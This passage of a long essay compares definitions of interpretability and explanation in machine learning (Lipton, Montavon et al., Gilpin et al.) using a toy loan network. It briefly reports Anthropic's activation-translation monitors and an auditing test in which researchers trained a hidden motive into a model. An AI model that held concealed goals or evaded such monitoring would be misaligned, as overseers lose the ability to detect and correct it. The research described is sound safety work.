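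Post-hoc interpretation often depends on behaviour alone. For example, a savings score of 4 would have got the refused applicant her loan under either version. But explanation by example can depend on the implementation if a program looks for similar cases in the network's inner layer, since the sentence has no such layer. For her scores of 3 and 2, the neurons a, b and c output 1, 0 and 5. Five other pairs of scores give outputs at a distance of √2 from these: (4, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 3). Judged by the raw scores, (2, 3), which swaps her two scores, is further from her than the other four, but in the inner layer it is just as close.

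### Whether the two branches share only a name

A human decision can have a post-hoc interpretation without any transparency, so why should "interpretability" cover both? Biran and Cotton, whose definition Miller adopted, use the word more narrowly. According to Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, they reserve it for a model's internal operations and hold that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable.

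Lipton suggests that one purpose of an interpretation may be to convey useful information of any kind. This is too broad to unite transparency and post-hoc interpretation, because a model's accuracy is also useful information, and he says people want interpretations for what accuracy leaves out. A better description is that both give people knowledge about a model beyond its outputs and scores, though this still covers very different things.

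Lipton says his division between transparency and post-hoc interpretation is not absolute, since some post-hoc methods try to uncover the significance of particular parameters. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, also show the two categories as connected. They sort post-hoc methods by whether the methods address what a model has learned or why it behaved in a certain way, and then by whether the methods work on any model or use the structure of one type. The search for similar loan applicants uses the network's structure, although its result reveals little about the mechanism.

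Transparency and post-hoc methods can also serve the same purpose. A doctor might discover the asthma problem from a negative weight in a transparent model, or from a post-hoc list of the factors that lowered one patient's predicted risk. For other purposes they are not interchangeable. For example, only algorithmic transparency can provide a guarantee about retraining. The objection that the two branches have no distinctive property in common seems right, but Lipton can accept it because he denies that interpretability is one concept. Their shared uses are enough to explain why researchers use the same word for both.

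### Research on the inside of networks

Mechanistic interpretability has features of both branches of Lipton's scheme. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The researchers began with transformers of at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96. Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to seek transparency, and decomposability in particular, but they apply it after training, to models that nobody designed to be readable, as in post-hoc interpretation. Lipton's scheme ties what people learn about a model to when they learn it, but the two can vary separately.

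For years the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to explain the mechanisms completely, but has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such translations, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Lindsey considers the work urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier,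 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One method of translation is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from copies of the language model under study. It starts from an activation h, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer. One copy, the verbaliser, turns h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, turns z back into a list of numbers AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

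‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original numbers and the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable. The researchers keep it readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the verbaliser's text contained the rhyme word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with mice, converted the edited text back into numbers and used them to shift the model's activity. The rhyme changed about half the time.

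This is close to Krening's arrangement, in which a second model puts the internal state of the first into words, so it belongs among Lipton's text explanations. The verbaliser does not learn to imitate human explanations of decisions, and the couplet experiment links its text to what the model does next. But the text describes a state at one point in the network, not the calculations before or after it, and the verbaliser is also a large network that nobody can step through. The progress Lindsey reports is therefore mostly in post-hoc interpretation, and the difficulty concerns transparency. The translations can still be informative in Lipton's sense. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15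 per cent of attempts with the translations and in less than 3 per cent without them.

Other researchers are more hopeful about decomposability. In *Neurons Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most individual neurons are legible. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that concise descriptions fit neurons and that researchers can predict their activity. If these results hold, they would fix the weak step in Lipton's argument about linear models, because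 both the inputs and the internal parts of a deep network would have intuitive explanations.

However, describing the parts may not be enough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on two internal components of a language model that both respond to the colour green and that standard methods describe almost identically. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one component changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other, which handles numerical colour codes, made no difference. In ten groups of similar-looking components, another language model tried to work out from the descriptions which one affected the answer. It scored 0.446 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the later components that each one influenced. The loan network has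 the same problem on a small scale, since "the total of the two scores" describes neuron c correctly although the lender's decision does not depend on the total.

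## Explanation as feature contributions: Montavon, Samek and Müller

Montavon and colleagues cite Lipton on the many meanings of words such as "interpreting" and "explaining", then give their own definitions for use in their tutorial. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". An explanation is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that "have contributed" to a decision for a given example.

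Images and texts are interpretable domains because people can look at them or read them. Word embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words) and inputs made up of undocumented features are not interpretable. An interpretation concerns what a model has learned about a whole class, such as "boat", while an explanation concerns a single case, such as the network's decision that a particular photograph shows a boat. Explanations often take the form of a heatmap. In the loan example, "approve" is the abstract concept and the pair of scores is the interpretable domain.

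Montavon and colleagues consider only post-hoc interpretability. By "understanding" they mean functional understanding, which characterises the model's black-box behaviour without explaining its inner workings. They therefore leave aside what Lipton calls transparency, although their conclusion uses that word to describe their own aims. The restriction to functional understanding fits poorly with their preferred method of explanation, which directly uses the network's internal structure.

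### Interpreting a class with a prototype

Their main technique of interpretation is activation maximisation, a search for the input to which the network responds most strongly. For a class ω, the search looks for the input x that maximises

log p(ω | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(ω | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class ω for input x, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared feature values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours inputs close to zero. A program starts from some input and repeatedly adjusts the features to raise the total. The result is a prototype of the class. For image classes, the prototype is typically a mostly grey picture with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, and it often looks unnatural.

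Researchers can get more realistic prototypes by replacing the penalty λ‖x‖² with a reward, log p(x), from a second model that estimates how probable an input is in real data. They can also search among the codes of a generator, a network that turns short codes into realistic images. Montavon and colleagues compared both methods with the original penalty on handwritten digits. The classifier was fully certain about every prototype, but only the two newer methods produced sharp, realistic digits. But if the second model fits the data too closely, the search finds a typical digit whatever the classifier has learned, and the prototype may hide the classifier's faults.

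The loan rule also shows that a single prototype can mislead. If f replaces the log probability and λ is 1/8, the pairs (4, 0) and (0, 4) tie for the highest value, 4 − 16/8 = 2. Someone who saw only one of these prototypes might conclude that the lender cares about one score and wants the other to be low. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may not fully represent a class and mention work that uses several.

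Neither prototype explains much about the applicant with scores of 3 and 2. The search can add a term that keeps the prototype close to her scores, but as this term grows stronger, the prototype approaches her scores and stops being informative. For individual cases, Montavon and colleagues therefore ask instead which features make the input representative of the class.

### Three theories of contribution

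Their definition of explanation relies on the word "contributed", which they do not define. A feature might contribute because a small change in it would change the output, because the output would be lower without it, or because the network used it in the calculation. A feature can contribute in one of these senses but not another, as the savings score shows. Each technique in the tutorial gives every feature xᵢ a relevance score Rᵢ, and the way it calculates that score implies a particular meaning of "contributed".

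Sensitivity analysis equates contribution with the effect of a small change:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay the same. The applicant's income score is the larger of her two scores, so a slight rise in it raises f by the same amount, and a slight change in savings has no effect. The derivatives are therefore 1 and 0, and squaring them gives relevance scores of (1, 0). Montavon and colleagues point out that such scores explain a variation in the output, not the output itself. For a network that detects cars, the scores show what would make a picture more or less a car, not what makes it a car.

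Simple Taylor decomposition does divide up the output. It compares the input x with a root point x̃, at which the output is zero, and uses the gradient there to estimate how much each feature's difference from the root point adds:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The scores usually fail to add up to f(x), because a straight-line estimate ignores the curvature of the function. ReLU networks without biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums) avoid this problem. In these networks, multiplying every input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t as well, so the function is linear along the ray from zero to x. The root point can then lie on this ray, as close to zero as anyone likes, and the formula simplifies to

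Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

with scores that add up exactly to f(x). The loan network has no biases. The applicant's scores are therefore 1 · 3 = 3 for income and 0 · 2 = 0 for savings, or (3, 0). A feature counts as relevant on this theory if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the structure of the network. It starts with the output and passes it backwards from layer to layer until it reaches the features. Let Rₖ be the relevance of neuron k, and let Rⱼ←ₖ be the share that k hands down to neuron j in the layer below. The shares have to satisfy

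Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ

and each neuron's relevance is the total that it receives from above:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

No relevance appears or disappears between layers, so every layer has the same total, and the relevance scores of the features add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this property, conservation, to the way electric current divides and rejoins in a circuit. Many papers call it completeness, a word that Gilpin and colleagues use for something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that several well-known methods conserve a total and differ only in how they distribute it.

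LRP therefore still needs a rule for dividing each neuron's relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative influences separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − β · aⱼwⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ

In this formula, aⱼ is the output of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight on its connection to neuron k. The sign + means that only positive weights count, and − means that only negative weights count. The numbers α and β must satisfy α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second part disappears, and each neuron divides its relevance among the inputs that increased its output, in proportion to how much each one contributed.

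### LRP on two networks for the same loan rule

For scores of 3 and 2, the first-layer neurons a, b and c of the network by Montavon and colleagues output 1, 0 and 5, and the last neuron adds half of each to get 3. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 first divides this 3 among the neurons:

- a contributed 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, so it receives 0.5.
- b contributed nothing and receives 0.
- c contributed 0.5 · 5 = 2.5, so it receives 2.5.

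It then passes these amounts down to the features:

- a computes x1 − x2. Only income has a positive weight, so income receives the whole 0.5.
- c computes x1 + x2. Income supplied 3 of its 5 units and receives 3/5 · 2.5 = 1.5, and savings supplied the other 2 and receives 2/5 · 2.5 = 1.

Income ends up with 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and savings with 1, so the relevance scores are (2, 1).

Montavon and colleagues justify this rule as a Taylor decomposition at each neuron, which they call deep Taylor decomposition. For each neuron, the method searches for the nearest point at which the neuron switches off, holding fixed any input with a negative weight. Neuron a switches off when income falls from 3 to 2 with savings unchanged, so income gets all the credit. Neuron c switches off only when both scores fall to zero, so they share the credit.

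The following network does not come from the tutorial and serves here only as a test. It has two neurons in its first layer:

d = max(0, x1 − x2)

e = max(0, x2)

f = max(0, d + e)

If income is the larger score, d + e = x1 − x2 + x2 = x1. Otherwise, d is zero and the sum is x2. The network therefore also computes max(x1, x2) for the lender's scores. At (3, 2), d is 1 and e is 2, so the same rule gives 1 to d and 2 to e. Neuron d passes its 1 to income, because savings has a negative weight in d, and e passes its 2 to savings. The relevance scores are now (1, 2), so savings has become the more relevant feature.

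Swapping x1 and x2 in this network gives a second network, whose scores are (3, 0). The tutorial's network is the average of the two, and its scores of (2, 1) are the average of (1, 2) and (3, 0).

| Method | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP (α = 1, β = 0), tutorial's network | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| LRP (α = 1, β = 0), second network | 1 | 2 | 3 |
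| LRP (α = 1, β = 0), mirror image of the second network | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Even the collection of contributing features, which is all the definition requires, differs between methods. It contains only income in some rows and both scores in others. Conservation doesn't determine which collection is right, because four of the five rows satisfy it.

### Continuity and pixel-flipping

Montavon and colleagues propose two measurable properties of a good explanation. Continuity requires that if two inputs are nearly equivalent, their explanations should be nearly equivalent too. To check this, they look for the largest value of

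‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

which is the total change in the relevance scores divided by the distance between the two inputs.

They use the function max(x1, x2) to show that sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition fail this test where the two features are equal. If scores could take any value, two applicants could have scores of (3.01, 3) and (3, 3.01). Taylor decomposition gives them (3.01, 0) and (0, 3.01), a ratio of about 426, and the ratio grows without limit as the applicants become more alike. LRP on the tutorial's network gives (1.51, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.51), a ratio of about 1.4. This is an advantage, since two almost identical applicants would be puzzled to get opposite explanations. But the second network also passes, with explanations of (0.01, 3) and (0, 3.01).

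An explanation is selective if it gives the most relevance to the features with the strongest effect on the output. Pixel-flipping tests this by removing features one at a time, from most to least relevant, and recording the output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation. On a network that recognises digits, Montavon and colleagues found LRP more selective than the two other methods.

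For the applicant, removing a feature can mean setting it to 0. If income is removed first, f falls from 3 to 2 and then to 0. If savings is removed first, f stays at 3 before falling to 0. Pixel-flipping therefore counts against the scores of (1, 2), but it cannot distinguish between (2, 1) and (3, 0), because it uses only the order of the features. The result also depends on how the program removes them. Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered images as realistic as possible, so that the network does not receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

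### Dependence on the implementation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same relevance scores, a property they call implementation invariance. They reason that people credit an output to the inputs without mentioning the steps in between. Training can also arrive at different parameters for the same function by chance, and an explanation should not depend on which parameters training finds.

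Ordinary gradients are implementation-invariant because the chain rule gives the same overall derivative whatever the intermediate steps. LRP in effect replaces gradients with differences over larger steps, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. The effect can be far larger than in the loan networks. If the lender added a million cancelling pairs of neurons to its network, each computing the savings score, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 would ignore the negative half of each pair and assign almost the whole 3 to savings, although no decision had changed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a similar construction for image classifiers, in which an equivalent rule moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that are disconnected from the output.

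Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), some of whom developed LRP, accept in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that implementation invariance is desirable. But they reply that methods like LRP treat a prediction as messages passing through a network, so the network's structure affects the result by design. Their remedy is canonization, which means rewriting the network in a standard form before computing the scores. For example, they merge batch normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers, into neighbouring layers. Canonization generally improved the explanations in their tests, though how much depended on which aspect of quality they measured.

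Canonization can remove known artefacts of network design, but neither loan network contains a layer it would apply to. To make the scores agree, somebody would have to choose one network as the standard, and that choice would decide whether income or savings was more relevant. The appeal to message passing is a weak defence of LRP in a tutorial that sets out to explain only black-box behaviour, though it would be a good one if LRP were meant to describe a mechanism. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also proves that LRP's rules for bilinear layers, which multiply two computed quantities, violate implementation invariance, so the problem extends to the networks behind modern language models.

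Implementation invariance does not yield a unique answer either. Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

With a baseline of (0, 0), this gives the applicant (3, 0) on every network. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are also implementation-invariant and conserve the total. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when the features are introduced one at a time, taken over all orders. If income comes first, it adds 3 and savings then adds nothing. If savings comes first, it adds 2 and income adds 1. The averages are (2, 1), the same as LRP's scores on the tutorial's network.

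The attributions also depend on the baseline. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, but all these numbers divide up the 3 points she did achieve. It might be better to compare her with an ideal applicant who scores (4, 4). She falls short by 1 in income and 2 in savings, and f is lower by the smaller amount, min(1, 2) = 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole shortfall to income, while Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues use almost the same example, min(x1, x2) with inputs of 1 and 3, and concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

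### Features unrelated to the target

Relevance scores can also be high for a feature that carries no information about what the model is trying to predict. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, explain how this happens with suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being predictive themselves. In one of their examples, the target y and a feature x2 are independent, and the other feature is

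x1 = y − x2

The best model is f = x1 + x2, which adds x2 back and recovers y exactly. Suppose y is 3 and x2 is 2, so x1 is 1. Both simple Taylor decomposition and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 then give relevance scores of (1, 2). The suppressor x2 gets twice as much relevance as x1, even though only x1 is informative about y on its own.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease raises the level of some marker. Men and women are equally likely to have the disease, but their normal marker levels differ, so an accurate model corrects for sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease. The team, which included Müller from the 2017 tutorial, also tested many methods on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were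 related to the target. Most methods, including LRP, failed to separate those pixels from suppressors.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that a method should give non-zero importance only to features statistically associated with the target. The 2017 definition requires only that features contributed to the decision, so this objection does not refute it. In the example, x2 did contribute, since the model's formula contains it. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish influence on a model's decision from a relation to the target, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim only to find the features a model uses.

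Montavon and colleagues recommend explanation techniques for validating models and for drawing insights from scientific data. But a scientist who wants to know which genes are linked to a disease needs features related to the target, and relevance scores alone cannot identify them. A suppressor, which improves the model's predictions without itself being related to the target, can also score highly. Pixel-flipping will not show that such a feature is unrelated to the target, because removing it makes the predictions worse and so appears to confirm that it is important.

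Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a more basic problem in image classification. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. When it no longer indicated the animal, their score on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

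Clark and his coauthors then computed heatmaps with five methods, including two variants of LRP. Every method highlighted the watermark in test images, even for networks trained on images without one. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

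This weakens the best-known success of LRP, the discovery that a horse classifier depended on a copyright tag. A heatmap that highlights the tag would not be good evidence of this dependence if a classifier that ignored the tag would have produced much the same heatmap. A better test is to remove the tag and see whether accuracy falls. However, Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the relevance scores, so their comparison would miss the difference if a method marked the watermark as evidence for a dog in one network and for a cat in another.

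### Whether the definition is too narrow

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, object that the 2017 definition of explanation is "unnecessarily narrow". They distinguish explanations that identify the attributes a system used, such as a heatmap, from explanations that also describe how it used them, such as a decision tree. They think the definition covers only the first kind. They also want explanations of how a model came to be as it is. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know which pixels were responsible, what in the training data led to the error, and where it might happen again.

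The loan case supports them. None of the applicant's relevance scores shows that the lender takes the larger of two numbers. Scores of (2, 1) would also be correct for a lender that added two-thirds of the income score to half of the savings score, and that lender would treat other applicants differently. Montavon and colleagues could reply that they define the word only for their tutorial, and that not everything worth knowing about a model has to be called an explanation. This answers the charge that the definition is mistaken, but people who receive only a heatmap will still lack the other information.

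The definition also leaves out the person who receives the explanation, whom Miller treats as essential when he denies that attribution alone is explanation. It mentions an interpretable domain, which implies a human who can make sense of it, but does not say which human. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) partly address this in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. In their example, a network predicts low strength for a concrete sample because the sample is young and contains little cement, although its high blast furnace slag content partly compensates. They point out that a layperson may not know what blast furnace slag is, and say that their methods implicitly assume features that the receiver understands.

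They also measure how easy a heatmap is to interpret by its file size. For one network, the average is 698 bytes for occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn and records the fall in the output), 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for integrated gradients. Doshi-Velez and Kim would call this a functionally-grounded proxy, and it does not depend on who is looking at the heatmap.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should define explanations by who uses them and for what purpose. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 71 per cent had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques between them. Across all methods, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had difficulty explaining the results to end users. The 2017 definition offers them little help because it doesn't specify what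 people should be able to do with the scores.

### From single features to combinations

Samek and colleagues widened the tutorial's idea of explanation in their 2020 review. They include explanations that assign relevance to pairs of features. When a network judges two photographs of aeroplanes to be similar, for instance, such a method can show that the front of one plane matched the front of the other. They also discuss explanations in terms of concepts, such as colour or material, and a technique that clusters the heatmaps of an entire data set to discover the strategies a model uses. This clustering technique goes beyond the tutorial's 2017 definition, which covers only a single example.

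Montavon, Samek and Müller also discuss which quantity an explanation should divide among the input features. In a picture with a car and a locomotive, both contribute to the network's raw score for "passenger car". If the explanation instead divides the evidence for that class relative to the other classes, the locomotive counts against "passenger car".

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024), whose coauthors include Montavon and Müller, assigns relevance to logical relations between features. One example is a network that classifies the sentence "That was not bad" as positive. LRP gives high relevance to both "not" and "bad". The paper's method gives high relevance to the combination "not and bad", but low relevance to either word in the absence of the other. A reader can therefore tell that the network responded to the phrase rather than to two separately positive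 words.

To measure a combination, they start from a function A that measures the relevance of a set of features, and calculate

A(I and J) = A(I) + A(J) − A(IJ)

For the loan, A can be the fall in the output when the features in the set are changed to 0. Removing income lowers f from 3 to 2, so its relevance is 1. Removing savings changes nothing, so its relevance is 0. Removing both lowers f by 3. The relevance of the combination is therefore 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The negative number means the two scores overlap. Income alone would produce an output of 3 and savings alone 2, but together they produce 3 rather than 5.

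This describes the role of savings better than any single score does. Savings would have counted for 2 points if the applicant had had no income, but added nothing given the income she had. The description also partly answers Sheh and Monteath's objection, because it shows something about how the lender used the scores. However, the number of possible combinations doubles with each new feature. Two features have three non-empty combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Schnake and colleagues therefore let users choose which relations to ask about, or have a program search for the formula that best matches the model's prediction.

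## Explanation as understandable and complete description: Gilpin and colleagues

Scores for combinations of features reveal more about the lender's rule than single scores do, but there are many more of them to read. Gilpin and colleagues see this conflict between accuracy and ease of understanding as the main challenge in explaining AI. They judge an explanation by two measures:

- **Interpretability:** the explanation describes the system's internals in a way people can understand. It must be simple enough for the user and use a vocabulary that means something to that user, so success depends on the user's knowledge, cognition and biases.
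- **Completeness:** the explanation describes the system's operation accurately. One explanation is more complete than another if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with the conservation of relevance scores.

Gilpin and colleagues are less definite about what an explanation is. They draw on philosophical work about why-questions and suggest that an answer is good enough when the person can no longer keep asking why. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, treats their definition of an explanation as the answer to a why-question. Their standard for a good enough answer is hard to meet in the loan case. If the lender tells the refused applicant that neither of her scores was 4, she can ask why the lender requires a 4. Even a full printout of the network would not contain the answer,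 because the reason lies with the people who chose the rule.

### Why interpretability is not enough

Gilpin and colleagues argue that interpretability alone is insufficient, and that people need explainability before they can trust a black box. They say an explainable model must also be complete, meaning that it can defend its actions, answer relevant questions and be audited. They add that explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true. Whether these claims hold depends on what "interpretability" means, and they use the word in three ways.

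The introduction treats interpretability as a field, which the paper loosely describes as the study of a model's actual and possible behaviour. Anyone who fully understood that behaviour could predict what the model would do, and would already have a complete account of it. The claim that interpretability is insufficient is therefore doubtful on this reading, unless it means only that the field's methods could not provide such understanding in 2018. Comparing interpretability with explainable models also makes no sense if interpretability is a field.

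Elsewhere, Gilpin and colleagues treat interpretability as a property of models. A system is interpretable if it produces descriptions that a person can understand, but the descriptions need not be true. A loan model that produced the sentence "the applicant is too old" would qualify even if it had no data on age. An interpretable model therefore need not be explainable. If an explainable model is one that is both interpretable and complete, then every explainable model is interpretable by definition. However, Gilpin and colleagues also describe explainable models as those that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust "or" give insight into the causes of decisions. A model might gain trust through a good record without describing anything, so on this looser description an explainable model could fail to be interpretable.

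When Gilpin and colleagues introduce their two measures, they treat interpretability as a property of explanations. The claim that interpretability is insufficient is most convincing in this sense, because a simple explanation can be wrong. But an explanation can't itself be "explainable", so the other claim has to be restated as one about explanations that do well on both measures, which makes it trivial.

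### The trade-off in the loan model

Gilpin and colleagues say that it is difficult to achieve interpretability and completeness together. The most accurate explanations are not easy to understand, and the easiest to understand often have little predictive power. The lender's 25 possible pairs of scores provide a simple test:

| Explanation of the lender's decisions | Pairs it gets right | What a person has to read |
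|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 16 | No features |
| Approve if income is 4 | 21 | One feature |
| Approve if either score is 4 | 25 | Two features |
| A list of every pair with its decision | 25 | 25 entries |
| A printout of the network | 25 | Four neurons and nine weights |

The proxy model "approve if income is 4" is wrong only about the four pairs with a savings score of 4 and a lower income score. Adding savings to the explanation corrects all four errors, so there is a small trade-off between these two rows. But the trade-off is not universal, because the full rule is both complete and easy to understand, and the longer explanations below it do not help anyone anticipate more decisions. Gilpin and colleagues' claim that it is difficult to achieve both aims allows for this exception, but their unqualified statement about the most accurate explanations is false for this lender.

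The figure of 21 out of 25 gives every pair of scores equal weight. If half of the lender's actual applicants had high savings and modest incomes, the proxy would be wrong about half of all applicants. But it is right about all nine pairs within one point of the refused applicant's scores. Gilpin and colleagues accept this kind of local completeness and recommend it for proxy methods such as LIME, which varies an input, records the black box's outputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. Their definition does not specify which situations to count, and that choice can change which of two explanations is more complete.

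Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned a similar idea into a number. They measure how well a set of concepts, such as "grass" or "animal head", allows someone to recover a network's predictions:

η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r)

A_c is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone, A_f is the accuracy of the full model, and A_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If income is the only concept in the loan case, A_c is 21/25 = 0.84, A_f is 1 and A_r is 0.5, so η is 0.68.

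Completeness need not rise steadily as an explanation gets longer. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, where each concept is present half the time. A person who knows about all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so η is 0, and adding the last concept raises η to 1. Yeh and colleagues also point out that a set of concepts may score highly without making sense to people, which suggests that the network relies on something hard to explain.

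### The trade-off in large networks

Gilpin and colleagues say that a self-contained program such as a neural network can always be given a perfectly complete explanation by revealing every operation and parameter. ResNet has about 50 million parameters, and reading one per second without a break would take about 19 months. Carrying out the 10 billion operations for a single picture at the same speed would take more than 300 years. Such a list is useless to a person, and it may not be complete by their own definition, since nobody could use it to anticipate the network's behaviour without a computer. If completeness depends on what people can anticipate, it is not independent of interpretability.

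*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the trade-off. Rao treats an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f, and measures the complexity K of each function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, the explanation must be wrong about at least one input. This is because if g matched f everywhere, the program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g. A simple function has an equally simple explanation with no errors, which is why the trade-off does not apply to the lender's rule.

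The theorem applies to the function a network computes, whatever the network's size. Adding a million pairs of neurons that cancel each other out to the lender's network would make the printout enormous without changing K(f). ResNet's 50 million parameters therefore do not rule out a short, complete explanation, and no general procedure can calculate K to check whether one exists. Still, a rule of a few lines is very unlikely to classify photographs as ResNet does. The theorem also guarantees only one error, which may not matter to anyone.

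Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include the model's performance. Suppose that the right output for input x is y, and that the model gives it probability Q(y | x). Let e be a text from which a computer could calculate exactly how the model responds to x, with |e| characters that take at most L bits each. Then

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

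where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. If y is complex and the model performs well, the first term is small and the right-hand side is large, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter.

This result is strong for systems that write long texts or generate images, but weak for classifiers. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so C(y | x) is small however complicated the classifier is. Suzuki and Wang also use length as a stand-in for interpretability, but short explanations may be hard to understand too, not just long ones.

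Studies with people only partly support the trade-off. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which larger explanations with more cognitive chunks slowed people down and left them less satisfied. But Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, found that more complete explanations improved people's mental models of an intelligent agent and made the explanations seem more worth the effort. They distinguish completeness (how much of the system an explanation covers) from soundness (how truthful it is), whereas Gilpin and colleagues combine the two in one measure.

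The result may also depend on how researchers measure understanding. According to *Better Together?* (2024), earlier studies found that detailed explanations of a model's workings improved people's measured understanding but lowered their own ratings of how well they understood. Perhaps people realized from the detail how much they did not know.

### Whether a formula explains a credit decision

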